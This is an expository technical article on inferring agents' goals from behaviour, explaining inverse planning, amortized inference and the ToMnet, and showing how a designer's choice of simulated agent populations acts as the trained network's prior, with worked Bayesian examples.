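# How the choice of simulated agents acts as a hidden prior in networks that infer goals

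## Inferring goals with a network trained on simulated agents

Goal inference is working out what an agent wants from what it does. Psychologists treat it as one part of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. Computer scientists often call it inverse reinforcement learning, because it infers a reward from behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning uses a reward to produce behaviour. One way to automate goal inference is to simulate many agents, whose goals are known because the programmer set them, and train a neural network on their behaviour until it can infer the goals of agents it hasn't seen before.

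An agent stands in a square maze, eleven cells to a side, with a few walls and four coloured objects. It takes the shortest path to the green object, which is also the nearest, and consumes it, ending the episode. An observer who has seen the whole walk must say whether the agent wanted the green object or only wanted a short walk. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) puts both sorts of agent into mazes like this one. Its agents typically get a reward close to 1 for a favourite object and close to nothing for the other three. Most lose 0.01 for each move, so a favourite twelve steps away is still worth about 0.88, and the agent will pass nearer objects to reach it. Others lose 0.5 for each move, so twelve steps would take away 6, far more than any object gives, and they generally head for the closest object. If an agent's favourite happens to be the closest object,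 it takes the same path under either penalty.

Other explanations also fit that track. The agent may have preferred the orange object but either wrongly believed that a wall blocked the way to it or planned badly, for example by never looking more than three steps ahead.

A *reward function* states numerically what an agent wants, in this case the four object rewards and the penalty for each move. When it amounts to one preferred outcome, it can be called a *goal*. A *belief* is what the agent takes the state of the world to be, and it may be false. The *planner* is the procedure that turns a reward function and beliefs into actions, including any biases and mistakes. *Error style* is the way those actions fall short of the best ones for the agent's goal. It can be random, such as a stumble, or systematic, such as the three-step horizon. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences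 of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses *decomposition* for a planner and a reward function that together produce the observed behaviour. The green-object walk has several decompositions. The probabilities an observer assigns to them before seeing the walk are its *prior*, and the probabilities it assigns afterwards are its *posterior*.

### Writing down a planner and inverting it

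The older way to infer goals from actions is explicit inverse planning, in which a person writes down a model of how agents act and a program runs the model backwards. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, did this for dots moving through mazes. They first described the maze as a Markov decision process, a standard format that lists the possible states, the available actions, and each action's effect and cost. A dot could stay put or move in eight directions. Until it reached its goal, each straight move cost 1 and each diagonal move cost $\sqrt{2}$.

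Next they had to state how a dot with a given goal would choose its moves. A perfect planner would never take a wasted step, and a model that assumed one would break down at the first detour. So they let the choice be probabilistic:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking that action and then continuing towards the goal. $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent prefers higher-value actions. At $\beta = 0$ the agent picks at random, and when $\beta$ is large, it almost always picks the best action. An agent that follows this formula is called *Boltzmann-rational*. It makes mistakes, but it makes worse mistakes less often.

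The last step is Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal})\, P(\text{goal})$$

An agent in a corridor illustrates the two formulas. Goal A is three steps to its left, goal B is three steps to its right, and the observer initially considers them equally likely. If the agent wants A, stepping left leads to a total cost of 3 and stepping right to a total cost of 5 (one step out, then four back). The values therefore differ by 2, and the agent steps left with probability $1/(1+e^{-2\beta})$. After the observer sees a step left, the posterior for A is 98% with $\beta = 2$, the setting at which one of Baker and colleagues' models best matched human judgments in their first experiment. With $\beta = 0.5$, it is 73%. The step and the prior over goals are the same in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from how reliably the observer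 assumes the agent moves toward its goal.

How much of a person's behaviour counts as error also depends on the range of goals the modeller allows. Baker and colleagues begin with a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. A model that allows one fixed goal per person can explain the turn only as noise (a low $\beta$). If the model lets goals change, she may have changed her mind, and if it lets people have subgoals, she may have posted a letter and moved on to her next errand.

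People watched the dots, which the instructions presented as intelligent aliens, and rated where each was heading. The inverse-planning models tracked their ratings closely, including in some fairly subtle cases. When a dot walked around a wall that had a gap, people gave lower ratings to the goal it could have reached through the gap, and the model's ratings fell too. In the third experiment, where people predicted a dot's future path, the correlation between the best model and the ratings was 0.97. These results are good evidence about how people reason about movement in simple mazes, but much weaker evidence that this reasoning recovers what real agents want, because the experimenters drew the dots' paths themselves and compared the models with human judgments.

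An advantage of the method is that its assumptions are explicit. Baker and colleagues assume that the agent's costs depend on its distance to the goal, that it chooses actions probabilistically by their expected value, that its moves have the effects it intends, and that it sees the whole maze, so its beliefs are always true. Later models drop the last assumption. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) models an agent that has a goal, forms a belief from what it observes, and chooses actions probabilistically according to that belief, using the same exponential rule with beliefs in place of the true state. Inverting this model gives a joint posterior over goals and beliefs, so a walk away from the orange object can be evidence that the agent is indifferent to it or mistaken about where it is.

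The Boltzmann formula is still the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning, according to Pitis (2026) in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) calls it the standard model of human choice in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a program fits a reward function to people's comparisons of model outputs, usually with a single fixed $\beta$. The formula also has known weaknesses. Pitis derives it from axioms, and the central one requires that an agent's relative preference between two actions stay the same whatever other actions are available. This fails when some of the actions are near-duplicates. If an agent can reach the orange object by two equally good routes and the green one by a single route of the same value, the formula gives each route a probability of one third, so the agent goes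 for orange two times out of three although it likes both objects equally. Armstrong and Mindermann object that people depart from rationality systematically. Someone who makes the same mistake every day appears to want the result if the observer expects only random mistakes.

### Doing the inference in advance

Inverse planning is also slow, because for every new track the program has to work out how an agent would behave under each candidate goal. Accounting for the agent's beliefs makes it much slower. Baker and colleagues point out that optimal planning is computationally intractable for an agent that sees only part of its world, so any program has to approximate it.

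Amortized inference does that work earlier, during training. A network trains once on many simulated cases and then answers each new case in a single pass, so the computation used in training is shared across all the later answers. Cognitive scientists were using the term by 2014, when it appeared in Gershman and Goodman's *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*.

Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, explain the procedure with a thrown ball. A simulator takes a throwing angle, adds a random tailwind and some measurement error, and returns the distance the ball travels. The user wants to go the other way, from distance to angle. So the user draws 1,000 angles from a prior (a bell curve cut off at 0 and 90 degrees), runs the simulator once for each, and trains a network on the 1,000 pairs to minimise

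$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(\theta,x)\sim p(\theta)p(x\mid\theta)}\left[-\log q_\phi(\theta \mid x)\right]$$

where $\theta$ is the angle, $x$ the distance, and $q_\phi(\theta \mid x)$ the probability that a network with weights $\phi$ gives to the angle once it has the distance. The loss is small when the network gives high probability to the angles that really produced the distances. For a throw of 13 metres the trained network returns a distribution with two humps, because both a low and a high throw can land there. For 15 or 16 metres it needs no fresh simulation.

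Goal inference has the same structure. An agent's reward function, beliefs and planner are hidden, while its path through the maze is visible. A network can learn to infer the hidden quantities from simulated agents' paths, without a formula for the probability of a path given a goal. However, amortized inference can still rely on a hand-written model. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) keeps an explicit model of agents reasoning about one another and uses a network only to speed up the inference.

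An observer usually meets the same agent more than once, and its predictions should improve with experience. Meta-training aims to achieve this by training the network across many agents, so that it can infer a new agent's traits from a few observations. Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, illustrate the general idea with a biologist who finds three specimens of a new insect species, 16, 12 and 15 centimetres long, and wants to predict the length of the next. They assume that individuals vary around their species' mean with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, and that species means vary around 10 centimetres with a standard deviation of 3. Bayes' rule then puts the new species' mean at about 13.8 centimetres, below the specimens' average of 14.3, because the prior pulls the estimate towards 10.

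Binz and colleagues get nearly the same predictions from a network without Bayes' rule built in. In an outer loop, the network sees short sequences of lengths from one simulated species after another, and training adjusts its weights whenever it predicts badly. After training, the weights stay fixed. In an inner loop, the network then reads lengths from a new species, and its predictions become more precise with more lengths. Binz and colleagues know of no theorem that guarantees training will find this solution, but in practice it often comes close.

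### The ToMnet

Rabinowitz and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, applied meta-training to agents in mazes. Their network, the ToMnet (for "theory of mind"), learns from a long series of encounters, each with one agent drawn from the *agent population*, the distribution of simulated agents used for training. In each encounter, the network receives zero or more of the agent's past episodes and predicts what the agent will do in a new maze. Its input includes the maze and the agent's moves, but not the agent's reward function or a label identifying the agent.

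The *character net* takes past episodes as input. Each time step is represented by a stack of 11-by-11 grids that mark the walls, the objects and the agent's position, with the chosen action copied across further grids. A convolutional network processes each step, and a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, reduces the episode to a short vector. In the first experiment with goal-seeking agents, this vector had two or eight numbers. The character net adds up the vectors from all the past episodes, so the order of the episodes makes no difference. The sum is the *character embedding*, the network's summary of what sort of agent this is.

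The *mental-state net* takes in the character embedding and the current episode up to the step before the prediction. It outputs a second embedding, with 32 numbers for each cell of the maze. This embedding can represent whatever has changed for the agent since the episode began, such as which parts of the maze the agent has seen. Rabinowitz and colleagues left this net out for their simplest agents, which see the whole maze.

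The *prediction net* takes both embeddings and the current state of the maze and produces three forecasts:

- the probability of each possible next action (up, down, left, right or stay);
- for each object, the probability that the agent will have consumed it by the end of the episode;
- a map of where the agent will spend its time, which the paper calls a successor representation, at three settings of how heavily the near future counts.

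During training, the loss for each forecast is higher the less probability the network gave to what the agent actually did. The losses count equally, and training adjusts all three nets together.

That list does not include a reward function. Rabinowitz and colleagues note that the ToMnet, unlike inverse reinforcement learning, does not have to infer one explicitly. Anyone who wants to know the agent's goal must infer it from the network's predictions of which objects the agent will consume, or look for it in the character embedding. In the simplest goal experiment, agents with different favourite objects occupied different regions of that embedding.

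The ToMnet's designers wanted to move away from the method of Baker and colleagues. They write that earlier work relied on "hand-crafted models of agents as noisy-rational planners", a description that covers the Boltzmann formula. They wanted the network to learn from scratch both the models of agents and how to do inference with them. In their account, the trained weights, which hold what the agents in the training set have in common, correspond to a prior. The agent embedding, which the network forms while observing one particular agent, corresponds to a posterior. They describe both as "over agent behaviour", which is weaker than a prior and a posterior over goals. A network can correctly predict that an agent will take the nearest object again without determining whether the agent dislikes walking or has a short planning horizon.

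The approach is still in use. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), which trains a network to recognise a partner's intentions in a cooking game, credits ToMnets with "a learned prior over plausible behavioral patterns". In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) give their network separate outputs for an agent's beliefs and desires, and call the network a "structured amortized inverse" of the simulator that produced its training data. Like Rabinowitz and colleagues, they contrast hand-specified models, which are readable but brittle, with learned ones, which are flexible but opaque.

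Yet Doering and colleagues also list among their assumptions that agents are approximately rational. A simulated pedestrian with a destination follows a noisy, nearly shortest path to it. Baker and colleagues assumed something close to this about their dots, but here the assumption is in the code that generates the training data. The goal-seeking agents in the opening maze planned their routes with value iteration, an algorithm that finds the best plan for a given reward function. The ToMnet had to learn from examples that these agents walk efficiently, but the researchers had already programmed them to do so, and had given one agent in five a high penalty for each step.

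## What the designer decides when generating the agents

A program that makes training data for a goal-inferring network builds a maze, puts an agent in it and records the agent's path. Before the agent can take a step, the program needs a value for everything its behaviour depends on, and it draws those values from distributions that the designer wrote. Let $m$ be the environment, $r$ the agent's reward function, $b$ its belief, $d$ its planner, $\varepsilon$ the noise in its moves and $\tau$ its path. The program is then a joint distribution over all six, and the chain rule of probability splits it into factors:

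$$
\begin{aligned}
p(m,r,b,d,\varepsilon,\tau) = {} & p(m)\; p(r\mid m)\; p(b\mid m,r)\; p(d\mid m,r,b)\\
& \times\; p(\varepsilon\mid m,r,b,d)\; p(\tau\mid m,r,b,d,\varepsilon)
\end{aligned}
$$

The equation holds for any generating program, so any assumptions about agents come from how the designer specifies the factors.

The first factor, $p(m)$, determines which mazes occur, and this limits what a path can reveal. If all the objects were always equally far from the agent, no path would show whether it minds walking. $p(r\mid m)$ determines what agents want and whether that is related to where they are (people who like skiing tend to live near snow). $p(b\mid m,r)$ determines what an agent believes about the maze, which could be the whole true layout, only the part in view, or something false. Because this factor depends on $r$, a designer could include wishful agents, which tend to believe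 that what they want is nearby. $p(d\mid m,r,b)$ determines the search algorithm, its depth and its biases, and the factor for $\varepsilon$ determines how often and in what way a move departs from the planner's choice. The last factor is the simulation, which runs the agent and records the path.

The designer also decides whether a trait belongs to the reward function or the planner. Rabinowitz and colleagues made agents that favor nearby objects by raising the penalty for each move, which is part of the reward function. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, made theirs by shortening the planner's horizon, so that an agent walks to a small reward nearby without noticing a large one farther away. The two agents may take the same path, but only the one with the higher movement penalty gets what it wants.

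Strictly speaking, noise is part of the planner, but there is a good reason to treat it as a separate factor. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026), which models people doing laboratory tasks, separates the decision an agent makes from the action the experimenter records, and uses a parameter for the probability that the two differ. Someone who means to press left but hits right has slipped after deciding. The experimenter would record the same key press from someone who chooses right to find out what happens, but that randomness is exploration and belongs inside the agent.

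### Support, weights and dependence

Within this structure, the designer chooses which agents can occur (the *support*), how often each one occurs (the *weights*), and whether the result of one draw affects another (*dependence*). For example, the program might make an agent's error rate depend on its goal.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes an agent by its beliefs, utilities (the rewards), noise level, discount rate and type, and gives these "independent uniform priors on bounded intervals". The bounds set which values are possible, "uniform" makes those values equally likely, and "independent" rules out correlations between the parameters. The paper uses explicit Bayesian inference, not a trained network, so the effect of each choice is easy to see.

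The type determines whether an agent discounts the future hyperbolically, dividing a reward that is $t$ steps away by $1+kt$, and if so, whether it foresees how its preferences will change as a result. Suppose $k=1$, a donut shop worth 6 is three steps away and a vegetarian café worth 10 is five steps away. The discounted values are 1.5 and about 1.7, so the agent sets off for the café. Two steps later, the shop is one step away and the café three, so the values are 3 and 2.5 and the agent stops for a donut. Evans and colleagues call an agent Naive if it doesn't foresee this change and Sophisticated if it does. A Sophisticated agent may take a longer route to avoid the shop.

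One model included time-inconsistent agents in its prior. Given three episodes in which an agent went to a donut shop twice and a café once, it assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. Reweighting the prior to make very noisy agents less likely raised that probability. A model with no time-inconsistent agents in its support inferred instead that the agent prefers donuts, and could explain the café visit only as noise.

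Dependence between settings is easier to overlook, because a designer who checks each setting separately won't see it. Suppose agents run errands, half of them for medicine, which they badly need, and half for a snack, which they would quite like. The designer draws one error rate for each agent, regardless of the errand. Half the agents take a wrong turn on 10% of their walks, and the other half on 40%. Every agent is then as careless about medicine as about snacks, so the program can never generate one that goes wrong on 10% of its medicine walks and 40% of its snack walks.

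Now suppose another designer fills a population entirely with agents of that missing sort. In both populations half the errands are for medicine and 25% of walks include a wrong turn. But an observer who sees one walk with a wrong turn, and does not know the errand, should draw different conclusions. Under independence, medicine stays at 50%. In the other population its probability is

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.1}{0.5\times 0.1+0.5\times 0.4}=20\%,$$

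and a walk with no wrong turn raises it to 60%. Independence amounts to assuming that mistakes are no evidence about how much the agent cares.

Even when the designer sets the agents' parameters independently of their goals, however, their errors can depend on those goals. Suppose every agent follows the Boltzmann formula with $\beta=2$ and chooses between two equally distant objects, one of which is worth nothing to it. If the other is worth 1, the agent picks the worthless one with probability $1/(1+e^{2})$, or 12%. If the other is worth only 0.2, the probability is 40%. Although $\beta$ is the same for every agent, the formula produces more errors when the goal is worth less. With only one object, a fixed penalty per move and no discounting, the agent takes wrong turns equally often whatever the object is worth, because a step back always adds two moves.

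Whether people's errors are independent of the stakes seems to depend on the sort of error. *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior* (2019) uses a model in which agents choose how closely to attend and incur a penalty for attention, so they have reason to attend more closely when more is at stake. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested whether higher stakes reduce four well-known biases, including anchoring and base-rate neglect, in 1,236 college students in Nairobi. The highest payments were a hundred times the standard ones and exceeded a month's income. At these stakes, the students took 40% longer to answer but did hardly any better. Drawing errors without regard to the stakes therefore looks about right for biases like these, but it may not be for slips that come from haste. Money offered for a reasoning problem is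 also a different kind of stake from how much a walker cares about a destination.

Errors can also vary with the task. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans the same way across similar environments, but they call this a strong assumption because people probably have different biases for different tasks. Even so, simulators commonly treat errors as independent. For example, Doering and colleagues draw the noise in a pedestrian's route independently of the noise in the pedestrian's choice of activity and destination.

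### The ToMnet's goal-seeking agents, line by line

Rabinowitz and colleagues published every setting for the agents in their simplest goal experiments. The table lists these settings in the order of the factorization, with the rationality assumption in each.

| Part of the program | Setting | Rationality assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 11-by-11 maze with up to four random walls and four objects; an episode ends when the agent consumes an object, or after 31 steps | Moves always have their intended effect, so a bad result is never bad luck |
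| Object rewards | Four numbers from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.01, fixed for each agent | Wants are stable and nearly always come down to one favourite |
| Costs | 0.01 per move, 0.05 per wall hit | All agents dislike wasted effort, and to the same degree |
| Belief | The agent sees the whole maze | The agent is never ignorant or mistaken |
| Planner | Value iteration with a discount factor of 1 | The agent finds the best plan, and is perfectly patient |
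| Noise | A random choice between equally good moves | The agent never makes a mistake |
| Variant | 20% of agents pay 0.5 per move | An agent that settles for the nearest object has still planned perfectly |

The Dirichlet distribution produces non-negative numbers that add up to 1, here one for each object. Its density is proportional to

$$\prod_{i=1}^{4} r_i^{\,\alpha-1}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for object $i$ and $\alpha$ is the parameter. At $\alpha=1$ every split of the total is equally likely, and only about 0.4% of agents have more than nine tenths of their reward on one object. At $\alpha=0.01$ about 94% do. An agent that likes orange and green equally is still in the support, but only about one agent in a hundred comes close, so a network sees very few examples of divided wants.

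The cost of a move sets how far out of its way an agent will go for its favourite. At 0.01 per move, a difference of 1 in reward pays for up to 100 extra moves, and an episode allows only 31. At 0.5 per move the same difference covers fewer than two, so an agent bothers with its favourite only if it is at most one step farther away than the nearest object. (An agent that could stand still for free would do better to stay put than to pay 6 for a reward of 1, so presumably the charge falls on every time step.)

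No agent ever incurs the penalty for hitting a wall. The agents see every wall and plan exactly, and staying put always carries a smaller penalty than walking into one. A designer could raise the wall penalty from 0.05 to 5 without changing any path, so no network could recover its value from the data.

Belief, planner and noise each have one permitted value in this program. If two agents in the same maze start from the same square and behave differently, then apart from ties the difference must lie in their reward functions. The variant keeps this arrangement. Rabinowitz and colleagues added the high-cost agents to make the population more diverse, and they did it by changing a reward. The 20% is not an estimate of how many real walkers dislike walking. A designer who wanted short-sighted planners in the population would have had to add them separately, and here nobody did. (Their later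 experiments use agents trained by reinforcement learning, which are competent but not optimal.)

### A training algorithm that asks for a population

In the ToMnet paper, the population of agents is part of the experimental set-up. Hämäläinen, Çelikok and Kaski (2022), in *Differentiable User Models*, list it as an input to the training algorithm. They wanted software assistants to work out a user's habits quickly enough to help while the user is still busy. Psychologists already have detailed simulators of how people search a menu, but the paper reports that fitting one to a single user's behaviour can take 700 hours of processor time. Hämäläinen et al. therefore train a network on simulated users in advance.

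Their algorithm requires a distribution over users, a distribution over tasks and a cognitive model. The cognitive model turns a user and a task into a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a user and a task from their distributions.
2. Run the cognitive model to get that user's policy for that task.
3. Let the policy act, and record some trajectories.
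4. Adjust the network to predict the user's actions better from the recorded behaviour.

The network has two parts. One reads the recorded behaviour and returns a distribution over $z$, a list of numbers that stands for this user on this task. The other takes $z$ and a state and returns a probability for each action. Together they minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta),\,s}\Big[\,\delta\big(\pi(a\mid s),\; \hat p(a\mid s,\text{observed behaviour})\big)\Big]$$

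where $\theta$ is the user and task together, $\pi$ is the user's true policy, $\hat p$ is the network's prediction, and $\delta$ measures how far apart they are. The expectation is an average over $p(\theta)$, the distribution the designer supplied. If a type of user makes up half of that distribution, the network's errors on that type supply half the terms in the average. Users outside the support supply none. *PriorGuide* (2025), which is about networks trained on simulations in the sciences generally, calls the corresponding distribution the "training prior".

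For their first experiment, Hämäläinen and colleagues set these inputs to 10-by-10 grids and agents that plan by Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of working through all of them. Each agent has one rewarding cell and one penalised cell, drawn uniformly from the grid, and plans between 5 and 10 moves ahead. At each step, some agents reuse their earlier planning and others start afresh.

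Half the agents see the whole grid, while the rest cannot see a rewarding or penalised cell that lies beyond their planning depth. What these agents believe about the grid therefore depends on how far ahead they plan, and no agent in the population plans ten moves ahead while seeing only five. Agents with limited sight also tend not to explore when the rewarding cell is out of view. If one of them doesn't head for that cell, it may not know where the cell is.

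A second experiment, on how people's eyes search a drop-down menu, measured how much a wrong cognitive model lowers prediction accuracy. Hämäläinen and colleagues trained one network on accurate simulated users and another on users whose gaze went to a random wrong place about 35% of the time. They then tested both on the accurate users. After nine observed episodes, the first network predicted the users' actions with an accuracy of 0.955, and the second with 0.865. The loss is fairly small, but the model's error was random noise, which is the easy case. Hämäläinen and colleagues leave systematic biases to future studies.

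### Agents that forget

A designer who wants more lifelike agents can keep the optimal planning and limit something else, such as memory. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) does this with an agent that starts in the hallway of a T-shaped maze. The agent has to look into a room at the bottom to see an object, such as a ball, and then walk to the arm of the T that holds the same object. At every step, each stored sighting of the object turns into a default value with probability $\theta$. The agent forms its belief by Bayes' rule from what remains in memory, then chooses actions with the Boltzmann formula.

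With $\theta=0.4$, a single sighting survives three rounds of forgetting with probability $0.6^3$, or 22%. If the agent looks four times in a row before it leaves, the chance that at least one sighting survives three rounds after the last look is 40%. The agents that Zhu and colleagues trained with this $\theta$ learned to take extra looks. Those with $\theta=0.7$ forgot, went back and checked again, and those with $\theta=1$ skipped the room and guessed.

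In the model, this behavior is the best an agent with a poor memory can do, though much of it looks irrational to an onlooker who knows where the ball is. That optimality is a strong assumption. Zhu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of eleven values of $\theta$ from 0 to 1, so every agent behaves as if it knew exactly how forgetful it is. In this it resembles the Sophisticated agent that steers clear of the donut shop. The population does not include an agent that overrates its memory and takes one quick look when it needs four.

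The agents also share the goal of reaching the correct arm quickly. The observer's model includes this goal, the rules of the maze and the way forgetting works, so it can attribute an odd move only to memory or chance. In a population with more varied goals, an agent that keeps going back to the room might do so because it prefers to be there.

Zhu and colleagues recover $\theta$ with a particle filter, which keeps many guesses and reweights them after each move. After 100 steps, the average error was below 0.01. However, the test agents came from the same eleven values of $\theta$, each equally likely, and the filter started from that distribution. The result is evidence that the method works when the designer assumes the correct population of agents.

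*Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) trains a one-pass network on forgetful agents, but to infer their limits rather than their goals. The agents click to reveal numbers in a branching tree, with each click reducing their reward by 1, and then choose a path through it. An agent looks one to three levels ahead and remembers only the last $K$ numbers it revealed. With $K=2$, an agent that uncovers a 4 and then two −2s forgets the 4. Under the random forgetting in the T-maze, it might have remembered the 4 and forgotten a −2. In both populations, what an agent forgets doesn't depend on what it values, whereas a person playing this game would probably try to remember the best number so far.

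## How training turns the population into a prior

The programs described above draw their agents from distributions, but the network sees only the agents' recorded behaviour during training. The population still ends up in the weights, because no network can have a lower average loss over many agents than one that reproduces Bayes' rule with the population as the prior.

Suppose there are 1,000 simulated agents in a corridor. At every step, 800 of them go left with probability 90%, and the other 200 go left with probability 10%. A network observes an agent's first step and predicts the probability that the second step will also be to the left. On average, 740 of the agents go left first (720 of the left-leaning ones and 20 of the others), and 650 of those go left again. The prediction that best fits the training data after a left step is therefore 650/740, or 88%.

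Bayes' rule gives that same number, even though nobody used it to get the number. After a left step, the agent is left-leaning with probability 720/740, or 97.3%, so the probability of another left step is $0.973\times 0.9+0.027\times 0.1=0.88$. If the designer had made 200 left-leaning agents and 800 of the others, only 260 would go left first and 170 of those would go left again, so the best answer after a left step would be 65%.

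### Why the posterior gives the lowest loss

The general argument needs four symbols. Let $i$ be an agent, $h$ the behaviour observed so far, $a$ the next action, and $q(a\mid h)$ the probability that the network gives to that action. The ToMnet's loss for a predicted action is $-\log q(a\mid h)$. Its average over the population is

$$L(q)=\sum_i p(i)\sum_h p(h\mid i)\sum_a p(a\mid h,i)\,\big[-\log q(a\mid h)\big]$$

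The network has no label telling it which agent it is observing, so $q$ does not depend on $i$, and the sum over agents can come first. That leaves

$$L(q)=\sum_h p(h)\sum_a p(a\mid h)\,\big[-\log q(a\mid h)\big]$$

where

$$p(a\mid h)=\sum_i p(i\mid h)\,p(a\mid h,i),\qquad p(i\mid h)=\frac{p(h\mid i)\,p(i)}{p(h)}$$

The right-hand formula is Bayes' rule with the population $p(i)$ as the prior. The left-hand formula is the *posterior predictive*, the average of the agents' action probabilities weighted by each agent's posterior probability.

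The last step splits the loss in two:

$$L(q)=\sum_h p(h)\Big[H\big(p(\cdot\mid h)\big)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid h)\big)\Big]$$

$H$ is the entropy, the uncertainty about the next action that remains even for an observer who knows the population exactly. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_a p(a\mid h)\log\frac{p(a\mid h)}{q(a\mid h)}$, which measures how far the network's answer is from the posterior predictive. It is never negative, and is zero only when the two agree. Training can't change the entropy, so the loss is lowest when the network outputs the posterior predictive for every history the population can produce. In the corridor with 800 left-leaning agents, answering 88% after a left step gives an average loss of 0.37 and answering 65% gives 0.50, and the difference of 0.13 is the divergence.

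The proof isn't specific to agents. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues prove the same result in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) for networks that train on synthetic data tables and then predict missing labels in real ones. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) describes its network as approximating the Bayes rule "induced by the training simulator, not a universally optimal one". *Spectra* (2026), a method for changing the prior after training, also starts from a posterior defined by the training prior.

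### When the network outputs a goal

A simulator can also attach each agent's goal $g$ to the training example as a label. The loss becomes $-\log q(g\mid h)$, and the derivation goes through with $g$ in place of $a$. The best output is now the posterior over goals:

$$p(g\mid h)\propto p(g)\sum_{b,d}p(b,d\mid g)\,p(h\mid g,b,d)$$

Here $b$ is the agent's belief and $d$ is its planner. The last factor includes the noise, and the formula omits the maze for brevity. *Learning to Infer* (Li and Yang, 2026) derives the equivalent result for networks that choose between statistical models. Each model has parameters that the network does not output, and the best output averages over them.

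Because of that sum, the network's answer depends on the designer's choice of planners, even though the network outputs only a goal. In the earlier corridor, with goal A on the left and goal B on the right, a step left made A 98% probable for an agent with $\beta=2$ and 73% probable for one with $\beta=0.5$. If half of the training agents have each value, the best estimate for A after a left step is 86%. If nine in ten have $\beta=2$, it is 96%.

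The type of loss also matters. Li and Yang show that a network trained with squared error on a numerical target moves towards the posterior mean instead of the whole posterior. For the 13-metre throw, the mean lies between the low and high angles, and throwing at that angle would carry the ball too far. If the target is an agent's reward function and the agent wants either the orange object or the green one, the posterior mean describes an agent that half wants both.

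### Random agents with known answers

Rabinowitz and colleagues checked the mechanism on agents without goals, for which they could calculate the exact Bayesian answer. A random agent chooses among five actions (up, down, left, right and stay) with fixed probabilities, wherever it is in the maze. They drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, as they did for object rewards, and called the agents drawn with the same value of its parameter $\alpha$ a *species*. With $\alpha=0.01$, an agent repeats a single action nearly all the time, while with $\alpha=3$ most agents use all five.

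They sampled 1,000 agents from each species and trained a separate ToMnet on each set. Each network received between zero and ten of an agent's past actions, each from a different maze, and predicted the agent's first action in a new maze.

The exact answer is easy to derive. The Dirichlet density is proportional to $\prod_k \pi_k^{\alpha-1}$, where $\pi_k$ is the probability of action $k$. An agent with those probabilities produces $n_k$ actions of each kind with probability proportional to $\prod_k\pi_k^{n_k}$. The posterior is proportional to the product of the two, which is another Dirichlet distribution with $n_k+\alpha$ in place of $\alpha$. Its mean gives the probability that the next action will be $k$:

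$$\frac{n_k+\alpha}{N+5\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the total number of observed actions. The prior works like a record of earlier observations in which the agent took each action $\alpha$ times. After one move to the left, the chance of another is $1.01/1.05$, or 96%, when $\alpha=0.01$, and $4/16$, or 25%, when $\alpha=3$.

The ToMnets' predictions followed these formulas. After seeing an agent act once, a network trained on the near-deterministic species gave a high probability to the same action, while one trained on the other species raised its estimate slowly. The Bayesian prediction depends only on how often an agent has taken each of the five actions, and the two-dimensional character embeddings similarly grouped agents by their most frequent action.

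Rabinowitz and colleagues then tested each network on agents from species it had not trained on. Both Dirichlet distributions give some density to every possible set of five probabilities, so the two populations have the same support and differ only in their weights. This difference in weights was enough to make each network better at predicting its own species, by about as much as the exact calculation predicts. After one observed action, the calculated average log loss for $\alpha=3$ agents is 1.6 if the observer assumes $\alpha=3$ and 3.5 if it assumes $\alpha=0.01$. The opposite mistake, assuming $\alpha=3$ for near-deterministic agents, raises the loss from 0.2 to 1.4. Overconfidence increases the loss more because an observer that assumes $\alpha=0.01$ gives less than 1% probability to each action it has not yet seen.

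They also trained one ToMnet on both species together. A Bayesian observer of this mixed population has to infer an agent's species and, within that species, which actions the agent prefers. The table gives the exact predictions for a half-and-half mixture and for each species alone.

| Observed actions | Chance of left next, $\alpha=0.01$ | Chance of left next, $\alpha=3$ | Chance of left next, mixture | Chance that the agent is near-deterministic, mixture |
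|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Left | 96% | 25% | 61% | 50% |
| Left, left | 98% | 29% | 84% | 79% |
| Left, up | 49% | 24% | 25% | 5% |
| Left five times | 99% | 40% | 99% | 99% |

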